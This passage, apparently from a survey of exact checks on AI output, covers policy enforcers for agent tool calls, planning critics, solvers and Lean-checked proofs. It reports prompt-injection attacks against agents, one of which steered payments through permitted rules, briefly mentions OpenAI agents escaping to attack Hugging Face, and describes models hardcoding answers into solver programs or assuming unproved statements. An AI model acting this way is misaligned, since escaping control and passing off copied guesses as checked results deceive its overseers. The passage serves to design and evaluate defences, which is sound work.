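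In *NOMOS*, a preprint from the company that built the system, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) use a model to turn a written policy into rules and then test the rules with an ordinary program. From "authenticate the user before any action", the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, so no user could log in. The program catches such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools. When Yu and colleagues switched these tests off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

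With the tests on, the enforcer greatly reduced the share of database changes that broke the policy.

| | Without enforcer | With enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% |

Yu and colleagues measured these rates independently of the enforcer, using a separate set of handwritten rules. The airline baseline depends on a strict reading of the policy, in which the customer must confirm each change separately. If one "yes" covers several announced changes, the baseline drops to 36.8%. With the enforcer, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, although it completed slightly more of its tasks.

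Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 were of two clauses that the model had never turned into rules. One of these clauses restricts where a refund may go, and without a rule for it, the enforcer allowed a refund to a card the customer had not used for the purchase.

### What strict rules block by mistake

How much enforcement hinders an agent depends heavily on the kind of work. Yu and colleagues also tested their system against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. In a banking simulation, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded without the enforcer and none of 288 succeeded with it. In eight of those 288 runs, however, the attack prompted the agent to make a payment that the rules permitted, to someone the customer had paid before. When there was no attack, the agent completed 79.2% of its ordinary tasks without the enforcer and 70.8% with it,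 a difference that could be due to chance in a test of this size.

In other simulations the enforcer blocked much more legitimate work, with a loss of up to 76 percentage points. The main rule depends on whether the user named the person or account that a call affects. That works when customers say whom to pay. But if a user asks an agent to read the team's messages and reply to whoever needs an answer, the agent has to contact people the user never named, just as it would in an attack. In a workplace chat simulation with a broader version of one rule, none of the 105 attacks ran, down from 15, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

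Some monitors have this problem too. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that caught most attacks in recorded runs but also raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless ones. A developer who reports only the number of attacks stopped, and not the false alarms, gives an incomplete result.

### Every route to an effect

All such enforcement works only if every way of producing the restricted effect goes through the software that enforces the limit. The refund rule protects the shop only if the refund tool is the agent's only way to move money. If the agent also has the database password, it can record a refund directly. The same condition applies to the £100 payment limit described earlier, where the proof covered only payments that went through the program.

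In the retail test, for example, the policy required the customer to confirm any change. The enforcer had a correct rule for this, but the rule did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address. Nine of the 40 remaining violations were calls to that tool.

Yu and colleagues trace the condition to complete mediation, an old principle of computer security that a system must check every access. They pair it with least privilege, the principle that each component should have only the permissions it needs. For example, a developer can keep the payment password in the enforcer, where the model cannot access it, and remove any tool the task does not require. A short list of narrow tools also makes it possible to examine the routes one by one.

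General tools make that much harder. An agent that can run any Python code can delete a file in many different ways, and a rule that detects one deletion command will miss the others. It is safer to run the code in an environment with no valuable files, passwords or network connection. But the environment must itself enforce these limits, and it can have gaps, as the attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents showed.

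A fault in the gate can also let calls through unchecked. In the software that Reddy and colleagues built, a call goes ahead if the gate's program crashes. They chose this to avoid blocking good calls by accident, which is reasonable in an experiment. In a system that moves real money, a crash should block the call, even though customers will then sometimes wait for a refund they are owed.

Finally, an agent's output can have effects without a tool call. In the travel simulation, one attack aimed only to change what the agent told the user, so a gate on tool calls could not block it. Similarly, an agent that isn't permitted to issue refunds can still write a convincing message to a clerk who can. A filter model might catch the message, but filters make errors, so it is more dependable to apply the refund rule to the clerk's request as well.

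## Exact checkers for plans, constraints and logic

The refund gate tests one action at a time. A program can also test a whole answer, such as a delivery plan, a timetable or an itinerary, if someone first specifies the requirements in a form the program can evaluate. This kind of test, called an exact check, always gives the same result for the same answer and, if its author made no mistakes, never accepts an answer that violates the requirements.

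A checker with that property makes retrying safe. In the earlier example, the checker missed one error in ten, so with repeated attempts every error was eventually accepted. If a model generates a thousand wrong plans, a sound checker rejects them all, and only computing time is wasted.

### Propose, test, try again

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, turn this into a general design, which they call LLM-Modulo. It works as a loop:

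1. The model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. The system converts the plan into a format that the checkers can read, often with the model's help.
3. Each checker, or "critic", tests the plan against one kind of requirement.
4. If a critic finds a fault, a controller collects the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
5. If every critic of correctness accepts the plan, the system returns it. After a fixed number of rounds without success, it stops.

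For formal planning problems, the critic can be VAL, a program that checks that each action in a plan is allowed and that the plan reaches the goal. Language models can serve as additional critics of style or preference, because the guarantee of correctness does not depend on those critics.

In one run, GPT-4o-mini planned a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400. The critics found that the chosen room required a longer stay and that the breakfast on day three was invalid or missing from the supplied data. The next prompt included the rejected plan and listed both faults.

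The loop is only as sound as its critics, and whether it finds a plan depends on the model, since the critics can only reject what the model proposes. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop and use them mainly to approve a domain's formal description once, before planning starts. They prefer critics to a single program that solves the whole problem, because a new requirement then needs only a new critic.

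### Results with the models of 2023 and 2024

The group first tried the loop on classical planning problems, with VAL as the critic. It solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds in Blocksworld, the block-stacking task, and 70% in Logistics, a delivery task. In a separate test, GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems. When the researchers obscured the names in Blocksworld, the loop solved only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plan that worked.

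Travel planning was harder, as *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) found using 180 requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark, whose rules cover budgets, room types and variety among restaurants. Ten rounds of feedback from critics raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from zero to 5%. With only the format critics, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 1.1%.

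A larger study, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), added three scheduling tasks. Each table cell gives the success rate of the model alone, then with up to ten rounds.

| Task (number of problems) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel (180) | 3% → 15% | 8% → 24% | 4% → 25% |
| Route through several cities (1,600) | 6% → 12% | 3% → 40% | 39% → 47% |
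| Meeting friends across a city (1,000) | 33% → 52% | 49% → 60% | 57% → 70% |
| Finding a time in shared calendars (1,000) | 37% → 62% | 56% → 83% | 73% → 89% |

Every model improved on every task, but the travel scores are still low. GPT-4o solved 24% of the travel requests. If each of its ten attempts had an independent 8% chance of success, it would have solved about 58%, so the failures must cluster on requests that the model keeps getting wrong even when told what the faults are. For the other 76%, a system that follows the rules returns no plan. This is better than returning a wrong itinerary, but few customers would pay for a planner that so often returns nothing.

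How the loop uses its rounds also matters. On the calendar task, telling GPT-4o-mini what was wrong with a proposed time helped more than saying only that the time didn't work, and naming the first fault helped about as much as listing them all. Asking for several candidates at each step raised its success rate from 62% to 87%. On the travel task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21% to 36% when later prompts left out rooms the critics had already rejected. Much also depends on the surrounding software. *TriFlow* (2025) divides the work into retrieval, planning and up to eight rounds of repair, and reports that GPT-4o passed 91.1% of 180 TravelPlanner requests this way.

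The guarantee covers only what the critics test. The goal of the meeting task was to see as many friends as possible, but the critic, as Gundawar and colleagues describe it, tested only whether each planned meeting was possible, so a plan to meet just one friend could pass. The calendar benchmark accepted only one answer to each problem, although some problems had several, and the researchers had to rewrite the test so that it would stop rejecting correct answers.

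A model can help to write the critics. In both studies, GPT-4-Turbo wrote code that matched the benchmark's own after small repairs, such as fixing a function call. However, the researchers had the benchmark's code to compare it with. A company that needs a checker for its own rules usually has no such reference, so someone has to test the checker on plans already known to be valid or invalid.

### Whether language models can plan without a checker

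The title of the LLM-Modulo paper says that language models can't plan, but the loop doesn't depend on that claim, since a checker is useful even if the model plans well. Kambhampati and colleagues had three main reasons for thinking that models can't plan by themselves. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. The success rate fell sharply when meaningless names replaced the familiar ones, which suggested that the model was recalling similar plans from its training text. They also argued that a model can't be reasoning in any principled way, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the problem is.

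In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested these claims on 360 new problems they generated in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some problems had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and VAL checked every plan they produced. Classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a plan, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

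| | Solved, familiar names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best model solved more problems than the winners of the 2023 competition, and only 14 fewer when the names were replaced with random strings. Recall may still have helped, because Gemini often identified the underlying puzzle in its reasoning text in four of the eight domains, despite the random names. But in the other four it solved only seven fewer problems in total, so recall can't explain most of its success.

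The argument from time per token also fails, because reasoning models can generate more tokens on harder problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated many more tokens on the problems with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning text grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan.

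Newer models do better still on some puzzles. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) gave seven models 320 boards of the puzzle in which numbered tiles slide into order, three times each. Some boards had blocked cells. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, and the models had to write out every move in one response, without tools.

| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it in the fewest moves |
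|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% |

Three models made only valid moves and reached the goal in all 960 attempts. By the rule of three, that puts their failure rate on such boards below about 1%, even if the three attempts at each board are counted as one. They also completed all 240 attempts on longer puzzles. Any valid solution counts as a success here, but the prompt asked for the shortest one, and even Astra failed to find it almost three-quarters of the time. On the longer puzzles, its plans took more than twice as many moves as necessary.

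The strongest language models can now plan, at least for problems of these kinds, but there is still good reason to check their plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 competition problems, and Corrêa and colleagues could count its successes only because VAL tested each plan. They also point out that the classical planners run on one processor core, while the models consume orders of magnitude more energy. A classical planner is usually the better choice for problems it can handle.

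Realistic requests give models more ways to fail. In *WorldTravel* (2026), a travel benchmark, the share of workable plans fell sharply once a request had more than ten constraints. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 533 solvable travel requests, using fixed rules to score nine aspects of each itinerary. The best model, GPT-5.6, met every applicable requirement in 46.2% of cases, and the median model did so in 6.6%.

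GPT-5.6 did worst in *TREK* on needs the traveller had not stated. If a request mentions an elderly traveller, for example, a table lists the facilities that person requires. GPT-5.6 met these requirements only 46.3% of the time, compared with at least 86.7% for every other aspect. A program can apply the table exactly, but a real traveller may want something else. The low score therefore reflects both the model's assumptions about what people need and the benchmark's.

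### No task without a criterion

In *The Task-Based Approach* (2025), Nechesov, Vityaev and colleagues, a group of logicians based mainly in Novosibirsk, argue that a task is undefined until somebody states what would count as solving it. Without such a criterion, any output counts as a solution. They define a task as a logical formula with unknowns, and a solution as values for the unknowns that make the formula true. They trace the idea to Andrei Kolmogorov's work on logic in the 1930s.

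Nechesov and colleagues open with the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which grows without limit. A language model gives that answer when prompted in the ordinary way, but gives −1 when told to use a method of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. If S is the sum, then S = 1 + 2S, so S = −1. They present the two answers as a contradiction that exposes the model's lack of understanding. But the model was given two different questions and answered each correctly. The example better supports their first point, because "find the sum" has no definite answer until someone defines "sum".

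A criterion is of little use if its checker never finishes, so the group wants checkers that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The halting problem rules out a general test for this, so they restrict how people write the checkers. In the core of their language, a condition may refer to "every item" or "some item" only within a given list. "Every hotel in this itinerary has a free room" is allowed, because the program has a limited number of hotels to check. They extend this core in ways that preserve the time limit, and claim that the resulting language can express every polynomial-time algorithm.

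In *Conceptual Framework for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Nechesov, Kondratyev and colleagues (2025) apply such checkers to language models' answers. Their framework relies on the fact that checking a solution usually takes less work than finding one. It is meant for uses such as digital twins of cities, which are computer models of real cities. They tested it on 2-SAT, a standard problem.

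In 2-SAT, each variable is either true or false, and each condition, called a clause, says that at least one of two things holds. The task is to find values that satisfy all the clauses together. Take three clauses:

(x or y), (not x or y), (not y or z)

Suppose a model outputs x as false, and y and z as true. The checker tests each clause in turn. The last column shows the results if z is false instead.

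| Clause | x false, y true, z true | x false, y true, z false |
|---|---|---|
| x or y | holds | holds |
| not x or y | holds | holds |
| not y or z | holds | fails |
| Verdict | accept | reject |

With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but the checker only has to look at each clause once to verify the model's answer, however the model arrived at it.

Now suppose the model replies that no solution exists. No single assignment can confirm this, because it is a claim about all of them, so it needs a certificate of another kind. Add a fourth clause, (not y or not z), and the claim becomes true. The proof is a chain of four steps, each of which uses one clause:

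- If y is true, z must be true, by (not y or z).
- If z is true, y must be false, by (not y or not z).
- If y is false, x must be true, by (x or y).
- If x is true, y must be true, by (not x or y).

Each value of y therefore implies the opposite value, so neither works. A simple program can check each step, and every 2-SAT problem without a solution has a chain like this. If clauses may contain three items instead of two, the problem becomes much harder, and no known type of certificate stays short in every case.

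Cheng and Ling faced the same difficulty in checking that a plan was the shortest, because they had to show that no shorter plan exists. They chose boards where, unlike in most puzzles, this is easy to prove. Each move shifts one tile by one cell, so if the tiles' distances from their goals add up to 40 cells, no plan can take fewer than 40 moves, and a 40-move plan must be the shortest.

Claims that something is impossible may also be harder for models to judge. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action is allowed and what it does, but made little difference to answers about what can be reached at all. The gap may not persist in the leading models, which are much larger.

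2-SAT is a weak test of the framework because solving it doesn't require a language model. An ordinary program can write each clause as a pair of if-then statements, as in the chain above, and follow them to find a solution or prove that there is none. The time this takes is proportional to the length of the problem. Asking a language model first takes more computation and can introduce errors. A better test would use a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, such as a large timetable. For a city, much of the work is agreeing on the criterion.

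### When the solver answers the wrong question

A solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of formal conditions, or reports that none exist. Solvers exist for logic, scheduling and planning. Arkoudas notes that they work well on many real problems even though the worst cases take exponential time. It is natural to have the model translate the user's question into a formal language, a step called formalisation, and have the solver find the answer.

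*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) uses a model to write problems in PDDL, the standard language for planning. On four planning tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6%. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% with or without it, so translating problems into PDDL adds little for some newer models on problems of this size.

The solver's guarantee starts only after the translation. Suppose a manager types "Ann can't work Monday and Tuesday", meaning that Ann is away on both days. A model could reasonably write this as

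not (Monday and Tuesday)

which forbids only working both. The solver returns a rota with Ann on Monday. The rota satisfies the formula, and the solver has made no mistake, but nobody turns up for work. What the manager meant was

(not Monday) and (not Tuesday)

The rota would pass again if it were checked against the first formula. To catch the error, somebody has to compare the formula with the request, or the rota with what the manager knows about Ann.

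A model can also bypass the solver. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to turn puzzles, schedules and block-stacking problems into programs. The prompt told the models to let the program find the answer. In 85% of cases, the models still did some of the solving in their reasoning text, by trying out values or ruling them out. This work was usually redundant, because the program then worked out the answer again.

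However, 9% of the programs that ran copied part or all of the answer from the model's reasoning text. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy need seats in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. A proper program states these conditions and searches for seats that satisfy them, while a hardcoded one just prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3". Other programs fixed only some of the values in advance, or arranged the search so that it would find the model's answer first.

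The table shows what happened when the reasoning text had reached a wrong answer.

| Program | Number | Correct despite the wrong answer in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the answer | 19 | 0 |
| Fixes part of the answer | 13 | 1 |
| Searches independently | 84 | about 27 (32%) |

When the reasoning had reached the right answer, all 26 hardcoded programs passed the test because they repeated that answer. A test that checks only the output therefore can't distinguish a program with a solver's guarantee from one that repeats the model's guess.

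Of the 84 independent programs, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the reasoning text, even though they had apparently searched for it. Most likely, the model misread the problem once and built the misreading into both the reasoning and the program, though Amonkar and colleagues allow that their method may have missed subtler copying. If a shared misreading is the cause, agreement between a model's own answer and its solver's answer is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

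Telling the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced the solving by only about a quarter. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders, and supplying the values only when the program ran, reduced it by 97% without any loss of accuracy, because the model no longer had the values it needed to solve the problem. This prevents copying, but a model can still misread the conditions.

Changing the numbers in a problem can expose some misreadings. For instance, more capacity can't lower a factory's best possible profit, so a program that reports a lower profit when capacity rises must contain a mistake. Running this test requires knowing which number in the program is the capacity. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) therefore has a model list every quantity in the description, with its type, before writing the conditions. Software rejects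 the result before solving anything if the conditions omit a listed quantity or include an unlisted one. Passing these tests does not prove that the formalisation is right.

In LLM-Modulo, people can approve a domain's rules once and use them for thousands of requests, which makes careful review practical. If a model instead translates every question into new conditions, each set may contain a new mistake, and reviewing them all brings back the work of human review.

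### Looking things up

The simplest exact check is a lookup. In *TREK*, every flight, hotel and attraction in an itinerary must match a record in a database of 212,530 entries, so a model can't pass by inventing a plausible hotel. Qi and colleagues deliberately used an artificial database because its records can be complete and consistent. Real hotels close and change their prices, so a lookup against real data is reliable only while the records are current.

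The same check would catch the invented court decisions described earlier. A program can extract each citation from a brief, look up its volume and page in a legal database, and compare the case name listed there with the one in the brief. The program doesn't rely on a model to judge whether the case sounds plausible.

The program's errors depend on what it counts as a match. A program that requires every character to match will reject a real decision because of a mistyped page number, while one that accepts similar names may pass an invented case that resembles a real one, as Feldman's *Himmelstein v. Comcast* did. A real decision may also be missing from the database, so the program should distinguish "no such case" from "could not determine". *interwhen* (2026), a system that checks a model's reasoning as the model generates it, similarly has its checkers return "Unknown" when they lack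 the information they need.

A match does not show that the brief describes the case correctly. The program can also check exactly whether a quotation appears in the decision, but the quoted words may come from a dissent or from a description of the losing side's argument. A good legal database may show whether a later court has overruled the decision, but someone has to read the decision to find out whether it supports the brief's claim.

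A system must also run the lookup every time and use the result. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and calculation tools, then secretly replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong value. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Sonnet 5. When the system always asked for a recheck before accepting an answer, both models returned to 100%. Repeating the calculation could fix the fault because it was temporary, but a permanently wrong record would be harder to catch.

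When calling a separate verifier was optional, the models called it in only 26 of 109 trials, and accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%. A model that has just invented a legal case may likewise not look it up, so the software that files the brief should run the citation check.

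## Machine-checked proofs of mathematics and software

The four-step argument that a 2-SAT problem had no solution is a small formal proof, and a simple program can check it. A proof assistant checks far longer proofs about mathematics or software. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, treats proofs as code, so a language model can write them the way it writes other code.

### How Lean checks a proof

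This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if *a* and *b* are each twice some number, then *a* + *b* is also twice some number. The other three lines give the proof. They use *k* and *m* for the halves of *a* and *b*, give *k* + *m* as half of the sum, and call `omega`, a procedure that searches for proofs of simple arithmetic facts.

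Lean expands these commands into a much longer proof, in which every step follows a fixed logical rule or uses a definition or an earlier theorem. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then checks each step. If a model had produced *k* × *m* instead of *k* + *m*, the proof would have failed. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 4, for example, 6 would have to equal 4.

The kernel checks only the finished proof, so the result doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote it. A model may find a proof by luck after a thousand failures, and the `omega` tactic may contain a bug, but the kernel will still reject any wrong step. Kang and Kim add that the check always ends, within a number of steps that depends only on the statement and the proof.

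Lean lets an author assume a statement without proving it, which is useful in unfinished work. A model could use this to assume the statement it was asked to prove. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, so whoever receives the proof should check that list as well as the kernel's result.

### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they concern 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

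International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some very ambitious claims: a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics papers came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results had been released without full verification. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some unformalised results could contain errors. It promised quick corrections and said that earlier versions would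 stay public.

The corrections began the next day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Fakti.bg says OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the errors, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says outside experts found the one behind the withdrawals.

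The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because the results released without full verification may contain errors that nobody has found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how often the model falsely reports a proof.

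Independent review has been slow, partly because many of the manuscripts are hard to read. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician told a colleague that one paper on a favourite problem of his was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. The colleague also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and the reply described it as "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence either way, because models have graded difficult proofs poorly. If the result has a Lean proof, the kernel's check of the logic is far more reliable.

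The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) searched 38 of the 372 families of results for new mathematical ideas and recorded which ones had Lean proofs. But Xie did not run the Lean code, so the survey does not confirm that the proofs pass.

### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

A Lean proof establishes the statement written in the Lean file. Somebody still has to check that this statement, including the definitions it relies on, matches the theorem in the paper. For example, a reader of the result related to the Riemann hypothesis has to confirm that the file defines the zeta function correctly. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI's catalogue marked the review status of this formalisation as unchecked. Such reviews take skill, and *LeanReviewBench* (2026) is a benchmark for them.

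The written argument can also differ from the Lean proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth. According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean proof and finds that they do not correspond.

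The theorem may still be true. Hansen thinks the Lean code does represent a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who reads the paper and uses an intermediate step from it in her own work cannot rely on the kernel's result, because the kernel never checked that step.

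Bastounis and colleagues also present a theoretical result, which they explain informally by saying that building an AI that always translates mathematics faithfully into a formal language is harder than solving the halting problem. This limits automatic translation in general, but people can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as these researchers did.

A proved theorem can be weaker than its announcement, as a dispute about physics shows. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a simplified version of the theory of the forces inside atomic nuclei. It described the result as part of another million-dollar problem. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who at first withheld it and later released the Lean code.

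Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only "weak existence". The official description of the prize problem excludes weak existence unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory, and Woit says OpenAI has not done so. He is a hostile critic, but he quotes the exclusion directly, so readers can check that part of his case. The kernel cannot settle the dispute, because it is about what the theorem means and not whether the proof is valid. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes the committee's assessments of the pure Yang–Mills result as mainly a check that the Lean statements agree with the written claims.

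### What a sorting program has to promise

For software, the theorem to prove is that a program meets its specification. A precondition is what must be true when the program starts, and a postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. Whoever runs the program is responsible for meeting the precondition.

Suppose a company asks a model for a function that sorts numbers from smallest to largest. An obvious postcondition is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. But a function that always returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Lean would accept a proof that this function satisfies the specification.

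The specification must therefore also say what the output contains. It is not enough to require the same values as the input, because a function could then drop duplicates. The output must contain each value the same number of times as the input. For the input 3, 1, 3:

| Output | Ordered | Same values | Same number of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | yes | no | no |
| 1, 3 | yes | yes | no |
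| 3, 1, 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last output is ordered and has the same number of each value.

This function also needs the precondition that the list contains no NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers produce for calculations such as 0 ÷ 0. NaN is neither smaller nor larger than any number, so a list that contains it cannot be put in order. If another program passes the function a list with NaN in it, the proof guarantees nothing about the result.

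To prove the postcondition for lists of every length, the model can use an invariant, as in the earlier example of the £100 payment limit. Suppose the function takes each number in turn and moves it left, one swap at a time, until it is in the right place. The invariant has two parts: the first *i* numbers are in order, and the list still contains the same numbers as the input. Here is what happens to the list 3, 1, 2, with the ordered part in bold:

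| *i* | List |
|---|---|
| 1 | **3**, 1, 2 |
| 2 | **1, 3**, 2 |
| 3 | **1, 2, 3** |

The invariant holds at the start, because a single number is always in order. Each pass extends the ordered part by one, and swapping two numbers doesn't add or remove any. When *i* reaches the length of the list, the invariant becomes the postcondition. An empty list is already sorted. The proof must also show that the function finishes, because a function that never returns can't violate the postcondition. It does finish, since *i* rises by one on each pass and each number can move left only a limited number of times.

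Even this specification doesn't include any requirement for speed. If the company later adapts the function to sort customers by surname, it may also want people with the same surname to stay in their original order, which the specification doesn't require. Such gaps are most dangerous when a model writes both the specification and the program, because it may choose a condition that is easy to prove. A person should at least read the specification, which is often much shorter than the program and its proof.

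### Proved code for graphics processors

People have proved substantial programs correct by hand, including an operating-system kernel and a compiler, in work published in 2009. A language model may reduce the labour, since it can write both the code and the proof.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, tried this on short programs for graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in neural networks. These programs are also called kernels, but they are unrelated to Lean's kernel. Models had to rewrite operations from PyTorch, a high-level programming framework, in CUDA, a language for Nvidia's GPUs. Ordinary tests are a poor safeguard here, because in an earlier benchmark some model-written GPU programs passed the tests but failed on other inputs.

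The procedure for each operation was:

1. A conventional program translates the PyTorch version into Lean, where it serves as the specification.
2. The language model writes the CUDA version.
3. Another conventional program translates the CUDA version into Lean.
4. A solver tries to prove that the two give the same results. If it fails, a model can spend up to 300 seconds on the proof.
5. A separate tool, VerCors, checks that the CUDA version accesses memory safely and that its parallel parts do not interfere with one another.
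6. If either check fails, the model receives the objections and tries again, for up to five rounds.

The results for 30 operations were:

| Operations proved | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Same results as the PyTorch version | 30 | 18 |
| Safe memory use and no interference | 23 | 23 |
| Both | 22 | 11 |

The obstacle for Opus 5 was the safety check, which it passed on all 15 operations without matrix multiplication but on only 8 of the 15 with it. The other seven programs may still have been safe, because VerCors needs detailed annotations of which part of the program may use which memory, and the model may have written these incorrectly.

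One rejected program shows how small an error the method can catch. Neural networks often replace negative numbers with zero, and Opus 5 wrote this as "if *y* is less than 0, return 0; otherwise return *y*". This is correct for ordinary numbers, but computers store both a positive and a negative zero. Negative zero does not count as less than zero, so the program returned it unchanged, while the PyTorch version returned positive zero. A random test would be unlikely to include that input. The model's next attempt was correct for every input, but the prover couldn't prove this and rejected it too. Because the prover was incomplete in this way, the model had to find a version that was both correct and provable.

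The guarantee has limits, most of which Browne and colleagues acknowledge. The Lean proof covers a sequential translation of the CUDA program, so the guarantee depends on that translation being correct. They wrote the translators as conventional programs because an earlier system had used a language model for this step and could have verified a mistranslation. They also trusted the solver's verdict without having Lean recheck it. Functions such as the exponential have no exact definition in their system, so the proof assumes that the PyTorch and CUDA versions compute them identically. That assumption can fail if one version runs on a GPU and the other on a CPU.

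The 30 operations were ones the translators could handle, and each model had one run, which took about 9 hours for Opus 5 and 14 for Terra. The study therefore doesn't show how models would do on arbitrary code. It also doesn't show whether the proved programs are fast enough to be worth using.

### What an accepted proof still depends on

Kang and Kim list four conditions, none of which the proof itself establishes, that must hold before a machine-checked proof of safety guarantees that a system in use is safe.

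- The checker is sound, so it accepts only valid proofs.
- The theory, meaning the axioms and rules behind the proof, is consistent.
- The specification says what people meant.
- The mathematical model of the system matches the system in use.

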